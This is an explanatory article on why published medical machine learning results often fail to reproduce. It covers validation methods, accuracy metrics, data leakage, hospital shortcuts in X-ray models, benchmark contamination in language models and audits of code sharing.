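# Reproducibility of machine learning results in medicine: how unsound model evidence reaches clinical use

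## What does it mean for a medical model's results to be reproducible?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the chance that a patient has a condition now (diagnosis) or will develop an outcome later (prognosis). Doctors have used simple ones for decades. The Framingham score estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX estimates the risk of a fracture. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which helps doctors decide who should take a blood thinner, adds up a few whole-number points. Newer models come from machine learning, in which software uses a large set of past cases to work out how the inputs relate to the outcome. The input can be an entire X-ray or years of hospital records. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a random sample of papers that nearly 250,000 articles developing clinical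 prediction models had appeared by 2024.

Most of these articles give a figure for the model's accuracy. Loosely speaking, the result is reproducible if someone else checks the figure and gets it again. They might check it with the same computer files, a reshuffled version of the same data, or patients in another country ten years later, and a figure can pass one of these checks and fail the next. A hospital that adopts a model mostly cares how well it will work on its own future patients, but the researchers who developed it usually had data only from their own past patients.

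### Training and testing

Developers start with records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Each record contains predictors, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or the pixels of a scan, and the outcome, which machine learning researchers call the label. Developers then train the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its estimates match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A conventional regression formula may have a dozen parameters, while a deep learning model can have millions.

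A model with many parameters, built from few patients, will also fit chance patterns in those patients' records, which is called overfitting. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed how large the effect can be. They used data on 20,207 patients from a trauma care trial to build models that predicted death within 28 days from four real clinical predictors and ten that were pure noise. On the full dataset the model scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then rebuilt it on random samples of different sizes, each time scoring it on the same patients they had used to build it. In small samples the score ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A team that happened to draw a high-scoring sample would have had an excellent result to publish without committing fraud or making a blunder.

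Developers need to test a model on patients whose data were not used to train it. Internal validation means testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The simplest version splits the records at random, say 70% for training and 30% for testing. In cross-validation, developers divide the records into, say, ten groups, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been the test set. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the records, rebuild the model on each, and use the results to estimate how much the original score overstates the model's performance. Collins and colleagues prefer cross-validation and bootstrapping. They advise against the single random split because in a small dataset it leaves too few patients for either training or testing, and because teams may be tempted to repeat the split until the result looks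 good.

External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another place or time. Randomly splitting one dataset does not count, although authors often describe the two halves as "independent", because both halves share the same scanners, doctors and record-keeping habits. Derek Driggs, a Cambridge researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Machine Learning Faces a Reckoning in Health Research*, described a "disconnect in research standards" in which machine learning researchers commonly split one dataset, while medical researchers expect an external one. As Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, "validation data" can mean the data used to tune a model's settings or the data used to judge the finished model, so a reader cannot tell which is meant from the statement that a model "was validated".

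### What the accuracy figures measure

Most models output a risk between 0 and 1. To act on this risk, a hospital chooses a threshold and flags every patient at or above it. Suppose a model runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of well patients it leaves unflagged, is 90%.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
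| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model flags 135 patients and 40 of them are ill, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 40/135, or about 30%. Seven alarms in ten are false, from a model whose sensitivity and specificity both sound respectable. The reason is that well patients outnumber ill ones nineteen to one, and a tenth of a large group is still a lot of people. In general:

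PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of all patients who are ill. Keep the sensitivity and specificity and move the model to a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the PPV rises to 67%. Move it to a screening programme where 10 in 1,000 are ill, and it falls to about 7%. A PPV from one setting therefore cannot be carried over to another, even if nothing about the model has gone wrong.

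Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold, which is one reason papers often report it first. Pairing each of the 50 ill patients with each of the 950 well ones gives 47,500 pairs. The AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score. At 0.9, the model ranks 42,750 pairs correctly; at 0.5, it does no better than chance. Some papers call it the AUC or "c statistic".

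The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so it does not measure whether the risks themselves are right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then be given a risk below 1%, and a surgeon following the model would advise against the more extensive operation she needs. The model would have lost its calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the outcome.

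The choice of threshold is a medical judgement too. Doctors often use 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. When the developers consulted clinicians from several countries, the acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC value, however high, makes a model "useful". Two hospitals running identical software at different thresholds will also report different sensitivities, and this difference is not a failure of reproducibility.

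### From paper to bedside

On the textbook route, a research team builds a model, validates it internally and publishes it, and then other teams validate it externally. Developers then turn the formula into software, either inside the hospital's electronic record system or as a separate program. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, note that regulators typically class such tools as medical devices and scrutinise the software as built rather than the model on its own. A hospital may next try silent deployment, running the model on live patients without showing its output to staff; *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* places this step between development and live use. Monitoring follows launch. At some point, an impact study should test whether patients do better when their doctors have the model than when they don't.

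Many models never go through most of these steps. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) followed up 109 papers that had each introduced a regression-based model. Only 17% of the models had been externally validated after development. The team also asked the original authors whether anyone had used the models on patients, and 17 of the 34 who replied said yes. Only four of those 17 models had an external validation, and none had an impact study. Authors whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply, so the replies are weak evidence of how often models reach patients, but they do show that a model can reach patients without either kind of study. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) examined 56 models already in clinical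 use and found external validation for 27%. For the rest, a hospital may have only the internal figure as evidence of accuracy.

### Three senses of "reproducible"

*Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (McDermott, Wang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three meanings of "reproducibility" and audits 511 papers.

Technical reproducibility means that the same data and code give the same numbers. This is harder to achieve than it sounds. Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020), in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, explain that software libraries silently fill in many settings with defaults that can change between versions. Training also uses random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed, and if nobody records it, the next run produces a different model. They cite a study from outside medicine in which changing the seeds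 alone could inflate measured performance as much as twofold.

Statistical reproducibility means that the conclusion holds when the sample, the data split or the random seed changes, though the exact numbers may vary. Conceptual reproducibility means that the result holds for new patients, in other places or at later times.

A result can be reproducible in one sense and not in another. In an invented example, a team predicts death after surgery with a script that wrongly counts every patient with an empty outcome field as a survivor. Anyone who reruns the script on the same data gets exactly the published AUROC of 0.88. Splitting the data differently gives 0.87 or 0.89, because the wrong labels are in every split. The error is exposed only when the model is tested at another hospital with complete records of deaths, where its AUROC is 0.70.

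A technically reproducible result can still be statistically worthless if the test set is too small. A team may have bug-free code but only 20 test patients, four of them ill, which makes 64 pairs of one ill and one well patient. If one ill patient drops from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom, the order flips in 16 of those pairs and the AUROC falls by 0.25. With a fixed seed, the code returns 0.94 every time, but a different seed selects different test patients and may return 0.69.

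A model from a large, careful study can still fail at another hospital. Suppose a model for kidney injury is built at a hospital where every inpatient has a daily blood test. At a second hospital, doctors order the test only when they are worried, so a missing value means something different there, and the model handles it incorrectly. A finding can also hold up when its original analysis can't be rerun. If a team publishes a short risk formula and then loses its data, but groups in three countries apply the formula to their own patients and find it accurate, the finding is better supported than most.

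Authors use different names for these senses of reproducibility. An earlier version of the McDermott paper, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019), describes the same three senses under the term "replicability". Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, use "exact" instead of "technical" and add a fourth type, measurement reproducibility, which is whether a tool gives the same reading on two scans of one patient.

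| Work | Same data and code | New split, seed or sample | New patients and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDermott and colleagues | technical reproducibility | statistical reproducibility | conceptual reproducibility, or replicability |
| *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* | technical replicability | statistical replicability | conceptual replicability |
| Colliot and colleagues | exact reproducibility | statistical reproducibility | conceptual reproducibility |
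| Beam and colleagues | reproducibility | (no separate term) | replication |

Two other uses of the term cause confusion. In the clinical statistics literature, Collins and colleagues use "reproducibility" for performance in new data from the same or a similar population, and "transportability" for performance in a different one. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. By their definition, the surgery model above is irreproducible, and so is any result inflated by data leakage, in which a model is trained or tested with information it would not have in real use. The different senses of reproducibility can also overlap, since a test on a new sample of patients from the same hospital could fall under the statistical sense or the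 conceptual one.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much each sense of reproducibility is worth. Critics have argued that rerunning code is a waste of effort, useful only for catching the rare fraud. Colliot and colleagues reply that honest errors are much more common than fraud and that open code and data help people find them. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, go further and treat technical reproducibility as the prerequisite for the other two senses. That seems a little too strong because, as Beam and colleagues observe, a replication does not by definition need the original data or code. An outside team does need the model itself, but only 34% of the 109 papers that Arshi and colleagues sampled presented the final model. The original code and data matter most when an outside test fails and somebody has to find out why.

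Conceptual reproducibility shouldn't require a model to work everywhere. Wu and colleagues point to the argument that a model can be valuable even if it is effective only in particular patient populations. How widely it must work depends on what is claimed for it. A model offered for one hospital must work on that hospital's next patients, while one sold nationally must work across a much wider range of hospitals and patients.

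### Why medicine is a hard case

Privacy is the first obstacle to reproducing a medical model's results. Laws such as HIPAA in the United States restrict the sharing of patient records, and removing enough detail to protect patients can also remove what made the records useful. Wu and colleagues searched papers on AI for health from 2018 to 2024 and found that 74% relied on private data or did not share code. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because their keyword search missed some public datasets. In a check of 30 papers, the search found public datasets in a third, while reading by hand found them in half. McDermott and colleagues warn that so many teams use the few public datasets that methods may end up fitted to the quirks of one hospital's archive.

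Health datasets also tend to be small and noisy, with measurements taken at irregular intervals, so chance affects results more than it does in a collection of millions of photographs. Which patients count as having the outcome often depends on how it is defined. One hospital may identify kidney failure from a billing code and another from a laboratory value, and the two rules will pick out different patients. A second team needs the exact list of codes to rebuild the outcome elsewhere. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development*, a review of 579 models built on electronic health records, found such lists for fewer than 20% of them. For some conditions, even experts looking at the same scan disagree about the diagnosis. Treatments and recording habits also change over time, so a model can lose accuracy even in the hospital that produced it.

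Commercial secrecy can also prevent others from reproducing a result. Wu and colleagues cite Google's breast cancer detection model, a high-impact result that critics judged irreproducible because the paper included too little detail and no code. A hospital that licenses a proprietary model can compare the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes, if it has the staff and time, but it cannot rerun the analysis behind the advertised accuracy.

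## Which errors make a useless model look accurate?

Data leakage can give an excellent score to a model that can't predict anything, because the model gets information it won't have in the clinic. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's machine learning studies. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected studies in 17 fields.

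Most of those fields are medical or biomedical. The survey's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), lists them. Eight deal directly with patients' health: medicine, clinical epidemiology, radiology, histopathology, neuroimaging, neuropsychiatry, autism diagnostics and nutrition research. Another five are biomedical: genomics, bioinformatics, toxicology, brain–computer interfaces and tractography, which maps nerve fibres from brain scans. The other four are software engineering, satellite imaging, IT operations and computer security.

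The figure of 294 is a lower bound, not a rate. Different fields use different names for the same error, so Kapoor and Narayanan could not search for every relevant review, and most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. The count also depends on judgement. In the preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, but they count only 16 on the Princeton University web page of the same title, where they keep the list current. By May 2024 the page listed 648 papers in 30 fields.

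Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. In four of them, test data get into training because the team has no separate test set, preprocesses all the data together, selects features using all the data, or leaves duplicates in both the training and test sets. In a fifth, the model uses an input it shouldn't have. In the other three, the test patients don't suit the claim being made, because their data predate the training data, they aren't independent of the training patients, or they differ from the patients the model is meant for.

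### Test patients who were also training patients

The crudest error is to score a model on the same patients used to train it, with no separate test set. According to the Princeton page, 27 of the 71 papers in a 2012 review of clinical prediction research made this error.

Duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. When a team merges several public image collections, the same X-ray may be in two of them, and a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can then label the test copy correctly just by having memorised the training copy. The Princeton page lists duplicates among the errors that reviewers found in radiology, dermatology and autism diagnostics.

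Different images of one patient are far from independent, so a model can look accurate if some are used to train it and others to test it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chest X-ray collection, which many teams use, holds 112,120 images of 30,805 people, an average of between three and four each. If a team splits the collection image by image, many people will have X-rays in both the training and test sets, and a large neural network can score well partly by matching the shape of a ribcage or the position of a pacemaker. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, describe a high-profile preprint on detecting pneumonia that had this flaw until an outside reader noticed it and the team issued a corrected version. Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from histopathology, the study of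 tissue under the microscope. A team claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had tested its model on other images from the patients used to train it.

The remedy is to split the data by patient, so that all of one person's data goes into either the training set or the test set. But whether a dependence between the two sets counts as leakage depends on the claim made for the model. A model that forecasts a diabetic patient's blood sugar from their own history may train on that patient's earlier data, because it will have that data in real use.

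### Choosing the predictors too early

Feature selection means deciding which measurements a model will use. A laboratory might measure the activity of 5,000 genes in 50 patients and want to narrow the list before training a model. If it uses all 50 patients to choose the genes and only then starts cross-validation, the resulting score is not a valid measure of how well the model would perform on new patients. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman demonstrate this in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*.

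One simulation has 50 patients, half of them ill, and gives each patient 5,000 features that are random numbers. Any model's true error rate on new patients is therefore 50%. The simulation selects the 100 features that correlate most strongly with illness across all 50 patients, including those later held out for testing. It then uses only those features to cross-validate a classifier that gives each held-out patient the diagnosis of the most similar training patient. The cross-validated error is about 3%.

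In a sample of 50 patients, a random feature's correlation with illness will rarely be exactly zero; the standard deviation is about 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, the 100 with the strongest correlations will all reach roughly 0.33 or more, positive or negative, by chance. One of these features alone would classify about 65% of the 50 patients correctly. Because the features misclassify different patients, all 100 together can classify nearly everyone in the sample correctly.

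Cross-validation is meant to expose this sort of luck, but it fails here because the features were chosen before the patients were split into folds. Suppose the first fold holds out five patients. Each feature was selected partly because its values in those five happened to fit their diagnoses. The chosen features therefore fit the held-out five about as well as they fit the other 45, and the classifier gets them right.

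Repeating the selection inside every fold fixes this. The analyst sets aside five patients, computes all 5,000 correlations on the remaining 45, picks the best 100 features, trains the classifier, and then applies it to the five. The chosen features will look as impressive as before in the 45. In the five, they have no connection to the diagnosis, because those patients played no part in the choice, and the error returns to about 50%. Each fold will end up with a different hundred features, but a laboratory that wants one final list can still draw it up from all 50 patients. The cross-validation then estimates how well this method of choosing features works.

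The mistake can be hard to spot. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a researcher who first searches the whole dataset for brain networks that differ between two groups, then builds a predictive model from those networks. They also cite a well-known 2017 article on predicting suicidal ideation in young people. When other researchers removed the feature selection leakage, the model had no predictive power left. The article had been cited 254 times and has now been retracted.

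### Synthetic patients and preterm birth

Preprocessing is what a team does to the data before training, such as filling in missing values or rescaling measurements. It can leak information about the test patients into training if the calculations include their data, as happened in a prominent study that claimed to identify cancers from microbial DNA. The clearest measurement of the effect comes from a team that rebuilt studies on preterm birth.

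Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen can record the electrical activity of the uterus, and researchers hope these recordings will help predict preterm birth. A public database released in 2008 has 300 of them, 262 from pregnancies that went to term and 38 from pregnancies that ended in preterm birth. Algorithms trained on such lopsided data tend to miss the rare cases. Many teams therefore oversample, copying the rare cases or synthesising new ones until the groups are equal in size. A popular method called SMOTE creates each artificial case by interpolating between two similar real ones.

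Oversampling is legitimate if the team splits the data first and adds artificial cases only to the training set. Oversampling before the split invalidates the test. The team has to add 224 artificial preterm recordings to match the 262 term ones. After a random split, about six in seven "preterm" cases in the test set are therefore artificial, and many of them are blends of real cases in the training set. The few real preterm cases in the test set also have near-copies in the training set.

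Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine learning studies that used this database and judged that only three had a sound evaluation. They suspected eleven of oversampling before the split. They rebuilt all eleven, filling in missing details as favourably as they could, and ran each one with oversampling before the split and again with oversampling after it.

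| | Published score | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven studies that reported AUROC | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.47 to 0.62 |
| Four studies that reported accuracy | 83% to 97% | 86% to 99% | AUROC 0.47 to 0.57 |

They could get near the published scores only by making the error. Without it, the highest published AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.62, and another study's fell from 0.94 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is also a poor measure here, because predicting a term birth every time would be right for 87% of these women, which is higher than one of the four published figures.

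Vandewiele and colleagues also tested the error on pure noise, using 10,000 random points with a tenth labelled positive at random. The AUROC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split and 0.48 when they applied it after. The real recordings probably do carry a weak signal, since the best corrected model, with carefully tuned oversampling, reached 0.65, but that score is far too low for a usable test.

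When a reviewer of their paper remarked that errors like these are quite obvious, Vandewiele and colleagues replied that many studies containing them had still passed peer review at high-profile journals. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy all come from the same four counts, so some combinations of scores are arithmetically impossible for a test on 38 preterm and 262 term recordings. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) uses checks of this kind to detect the flaw from the published scores alone, which is quicker than rebuilding the models.

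### Inputs that give away the answer

Even with a clean split between training and test data, a model can look accurate because one of its inputs contains the outcome, an error called label leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted hypertension using blood pressure drugs as an input. Patients take those drugs because a doctor has already diagnosed hypertension, so the model was predicting something the record already showed. Only patients without a diagnosis need the prediction, and for them that input is missing.

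Whether an input is legitimate depends on the task. The same drugs would be a reasonable input for a model that predicts strokes. No statistical test can settle this, so Kapoor and Narayanan want authors to justify their inputs in writing, on a form they call a model info sheet. Authors can ask whether the value would exist when the model runs, and whether it would exist if no doctor had yet suspected the disease. A sepsis model in wide hospital use had antibiotic orders among its inputs, which meet the first condition but not the second.

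Images can leak the label as well. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the tube. A model can score well by detecting the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn that in an emergency department such a model might clear patients with a collapsed lung because they don't have a tube yet. External validation may not catch this problem because doctors in other hospitals insert chest tubes too, so a model that is useless for diagnosis could score equally well there.

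*A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines an extreme case in two public autism screening datasets, each built on ten questions. In both, the "diagnosis" records only whether the ten answers add up to a set total. For the toddler version that total is four, and the rule holds in all 1,054 records. A model given the ten answers only has to learn to add them up, so its accuracy does not show whether it can detect autism.

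Splitting records at random can also leak information from the future. Suppose a team randomly splits records of COVID-19 admissions from 2020 to 2022. The training set then includes patients admitted in the same months as the test patients, and in later months, so the model can fit the variants, treatments and death rates of the period it is tested on. In use, the model would have no data from the month in which it makes predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan's rule for forecasting models is that no test patient should date from before the training patients. The Princeton page lists violations in software engineering, IT operations, law and political science, but none in a medical field. Random splits of records spanning many years are common in medicine, so it is more likely that reviewers haven't looked for the error than that it is absent.

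### How much does each kind of leak matter?

Rosenblatt and colleagues measured several kinds of leakage on the same data. They used brain scans from four studies of children, adolescents and young adults, the smallest with a few hundred participants and the largest with nearly 8,000. From each person's connectome, a map of how closely activity in different brain regions is linked, they predicted age, score on a reasoning test and attention problems. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Then they introduced one leak at a time. These are the results for one of the smaller studies:

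| | Attention problems | Reasoning score | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation without leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Change from selecting features on everyone | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Change from duplicating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Change from putting relatives on both sides of the split | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Change from correcting for scanner site on everyone | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
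| Change from removing background variables on everyone | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Leakage from feature selection made a model with no predictive ability look publishable to most readers. It barely changed the results for predicting age, for which the scans contain a strong signal. Leakage therefore distorts results most when the signal is weak, as it is for many of the outcomes that psychiatrists would like to predict from brain scans.

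Some leaks barely changed the score, and one, adjusting for background variables across the whole dataset, made the models look worse than they were. Having relatives in both the training and test data had little effect, partly because most participants had no family member in the study. When the team repeated the test on 563 pairs of twins, this leak raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04.

The effect of a leak also depends on sample size. Leaky feature selection had the least effect in the largest study, where the same features tend to be selected whichever patients are left out. In random subsamples of 100 people from that study, putting relatives in both the training and test sets changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. A leak that seems harmless could therefore make a model in a small clinical study look much better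 or much worse than it is.

Site correction may not always be safe. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that leakage through site correction would probably have a large effect if one hospital had scanned all the patients and another all the healthy volunteers. They also used fairly simple models and expect neural networks, which can memorise more, to be more vulnerable to leakage.

Ubaida and colleagues did a similar exercise in reverse. They took an autism detection program with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.999 and fixed its leaks in turn. Removing the two questionnaire datasets lowered the score by 0.362, by far the largest drop. The score fell another 0.080 when they replaced outputs that the program had generated from the diagnosis itself and stopped using the test hospital's data to choose between versions of the model. They then switched to the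 best of the legitimate models, which raised the score by 0.089. Fitting the site correction without the test hospital's data lowered it by only 0.013, in line with Rosenblatt and colleagues' finding. The final score was 0.632, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Shortcuts: recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Kapoor and Narayanan's remaining type of error is a test sample that differs from the patients the model is meant for. In one autism study, researchers left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. A model tested without them will look more accurate than it would in a clinic, where such cases are common.

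A test sample can also be misleading when its images come from the same hospitals as the training images. Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the NIH's hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

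The network scored 0.931 on patients from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It did better on the combined group because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. If you pair a random pneumonia case with a random case without pneumonia, about 73% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A model can rank all those pairs correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, they got an AUROC of 0.861.

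A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to indicate left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

This is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the disease in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. To check whether shortcuts had inflated the score, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

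| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict it, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The network scored higher at the training hospitals as their pneumonia rates diverged, but every group with unequal rates led to a lower score in Indiana than the balanced group did. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the scores at the training hospitals leave little doubt that the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

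Using data from only one hospital doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model could still use the department where an X-ray was taken as a clue to the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

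Early COVID-19 datasets were especially prone to shortcuts. Teams gathered X-rays of infected patients from wherever they could and took the uninfected ones from an older collection, so any difference between the two sources could help a model tell ill from well. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, with the 112,120 NIH images. Their network had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained on the Valencia images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both groups came from one region. The AUROC was 0.995 on Valencia images and 0.70 on the first dataset.

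They tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the outside images. They also tried counting a Valencia patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, but that did not help either.

They also edited images. In one pair, they swapped the left–right markers between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about even odds. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 pictures, also raised the estimate.

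DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that external validation can miss shortcuts that work in more than one hospital. A network can infer a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray in new hospitals too, and if either correlates with infection there, even the 0.76 is partly due to a shortcut. They estimate that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease.

Better data collection helps, but how much is uncertain. In an interview for the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both infected and uninfected patients. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a search of four COVID-19 datasets for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. Both were present in COVIDx, which computer scientists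 had assembled, and absent from the other three, which medical professionals had curated. One of those three supplied DeGrave and colleagues' infected patients from Valencia, whom they had paired with uninfected patients from another collection. A dataset can therefore pass such a check by itself and still produce shortcuts when merged with another.

### Exam questions that a language model has already seen

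Tests of large language models can repeat the oldest error, the lack of a separate test set, and outsiders can rarely check whether they do. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, and they or others then test them on medical exam questions. Two popular sets are MedQA, with questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, with questions from Indian entrance exams. Both are public, so the questions and their answers may well be in the training text, a problem researchers call contamination.

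In a hypothetical example, a model can work out 70% of the questions on a 1,000-question exam, but it has memorised the answers to 300 of them from its training data. It gets those 300 right and 490 of the other 700, for a score of 79%. The extra nine points would disappear on an exam with new questions, and the memorised answers would not help with a patient.

Contamination is hard to measure when a developer doesn't disclose the training data, because nobody outside can search it. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on MedQA, MedMCQA and other question sets, describes the usual workaround. Researchers prompt the model to complete, date or reproduce a question, and treat success as a sign of earlier exposure. A model can sometimes infer the question from the answer choices alone, so the study treats a successful reconstruction only as a proxy for memorisation. These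 tests can also miss contamination, because a model that fails to recite a question may still have learned the right answer from a discussion of it on a student forum.

*MedFact* (2025) reports a check for contamination in a new set of Chinese medical texts for testing whether models can spot factual errors. The team gave each model the first half of a text, asked it to write the rest, and compared the result with the real second half using ROUGE, a score for overlapping wording. The overlap was negligible for every model, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised these texts, but it doesn't apply to the licensing exam questions, which have been online for years. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (June 2026) notes from earlier work that contamination has to be measured separately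 for each test. That study covers models that answer questions about medical images, and the researchers knew of no earlier controlled audit of such models.

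## How much of the published research is unsound?

Nobody knows what share of published medical models would fail if other researchers rebuilt and retested them, because doing so is slow and often requires data the original team can't release. Auditors instead count what they can see in the papers. Some check whether the data and code are public, some grade the design and analysis, and a few look for suspicious patterns in the scores. These counts show how far a reader can trust the published figures, but not how many are wrong.

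### Papers that outsiders cannot check

McDermott and colleagues read 511 papers from machine learning conferences held between 2017 and 2019 and compared the health papers with those from other fields. The shares are approximate:

| | Health | Computer vision | Natural language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a public dataset | 55% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Released code | 21% | 39% | 48% |
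| Used more than one dataset | 23% | 80% | 58% |
| Reported how much the results varied | 44% | 21% | 32% |

The health papers did worse on every measure except the one in the last row, and even on that measure, more than half reported a score without showing how much it varied. Privacy explains part of the gap in public data but not the gap in code, because a team can publish code without releasing patient records.

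Most medical models appear in medical journals, which this audit did not cover. Wu and colleagues searched papers from 2018 to 2024 in both PubMed, the main index of medical journals, and three conferences on machine learning for health. Roughly 60–70% of the conference papers mentioned a public dataset, against about 25% of the PubMed papers. The share of papers with links to code rose at the conferences over those years, but hardly changed in PubMed, where it stayed below 20%.

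The largest recent audit, *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026), covered 3,967 open-access articles that cited TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for prediction models, or its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI. A language model read the articles, and two people checked its work on 500 of them. Only 12.2% of the articles shared code, though the proportion rose from 4.5% in 2016 to 15.8% in 2025. Researchers who cite a reporting guideline are presumably more careful than most, so the figure for all prediction research is probably lower.

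Much of the shared code would also be hard to run. Sounack and colleagues could open 380 of the code repositories. Only 37.6% of these listed the software packages they needed, and 21.6% specified package versions. Only 37.1% included any data, even a small sample.

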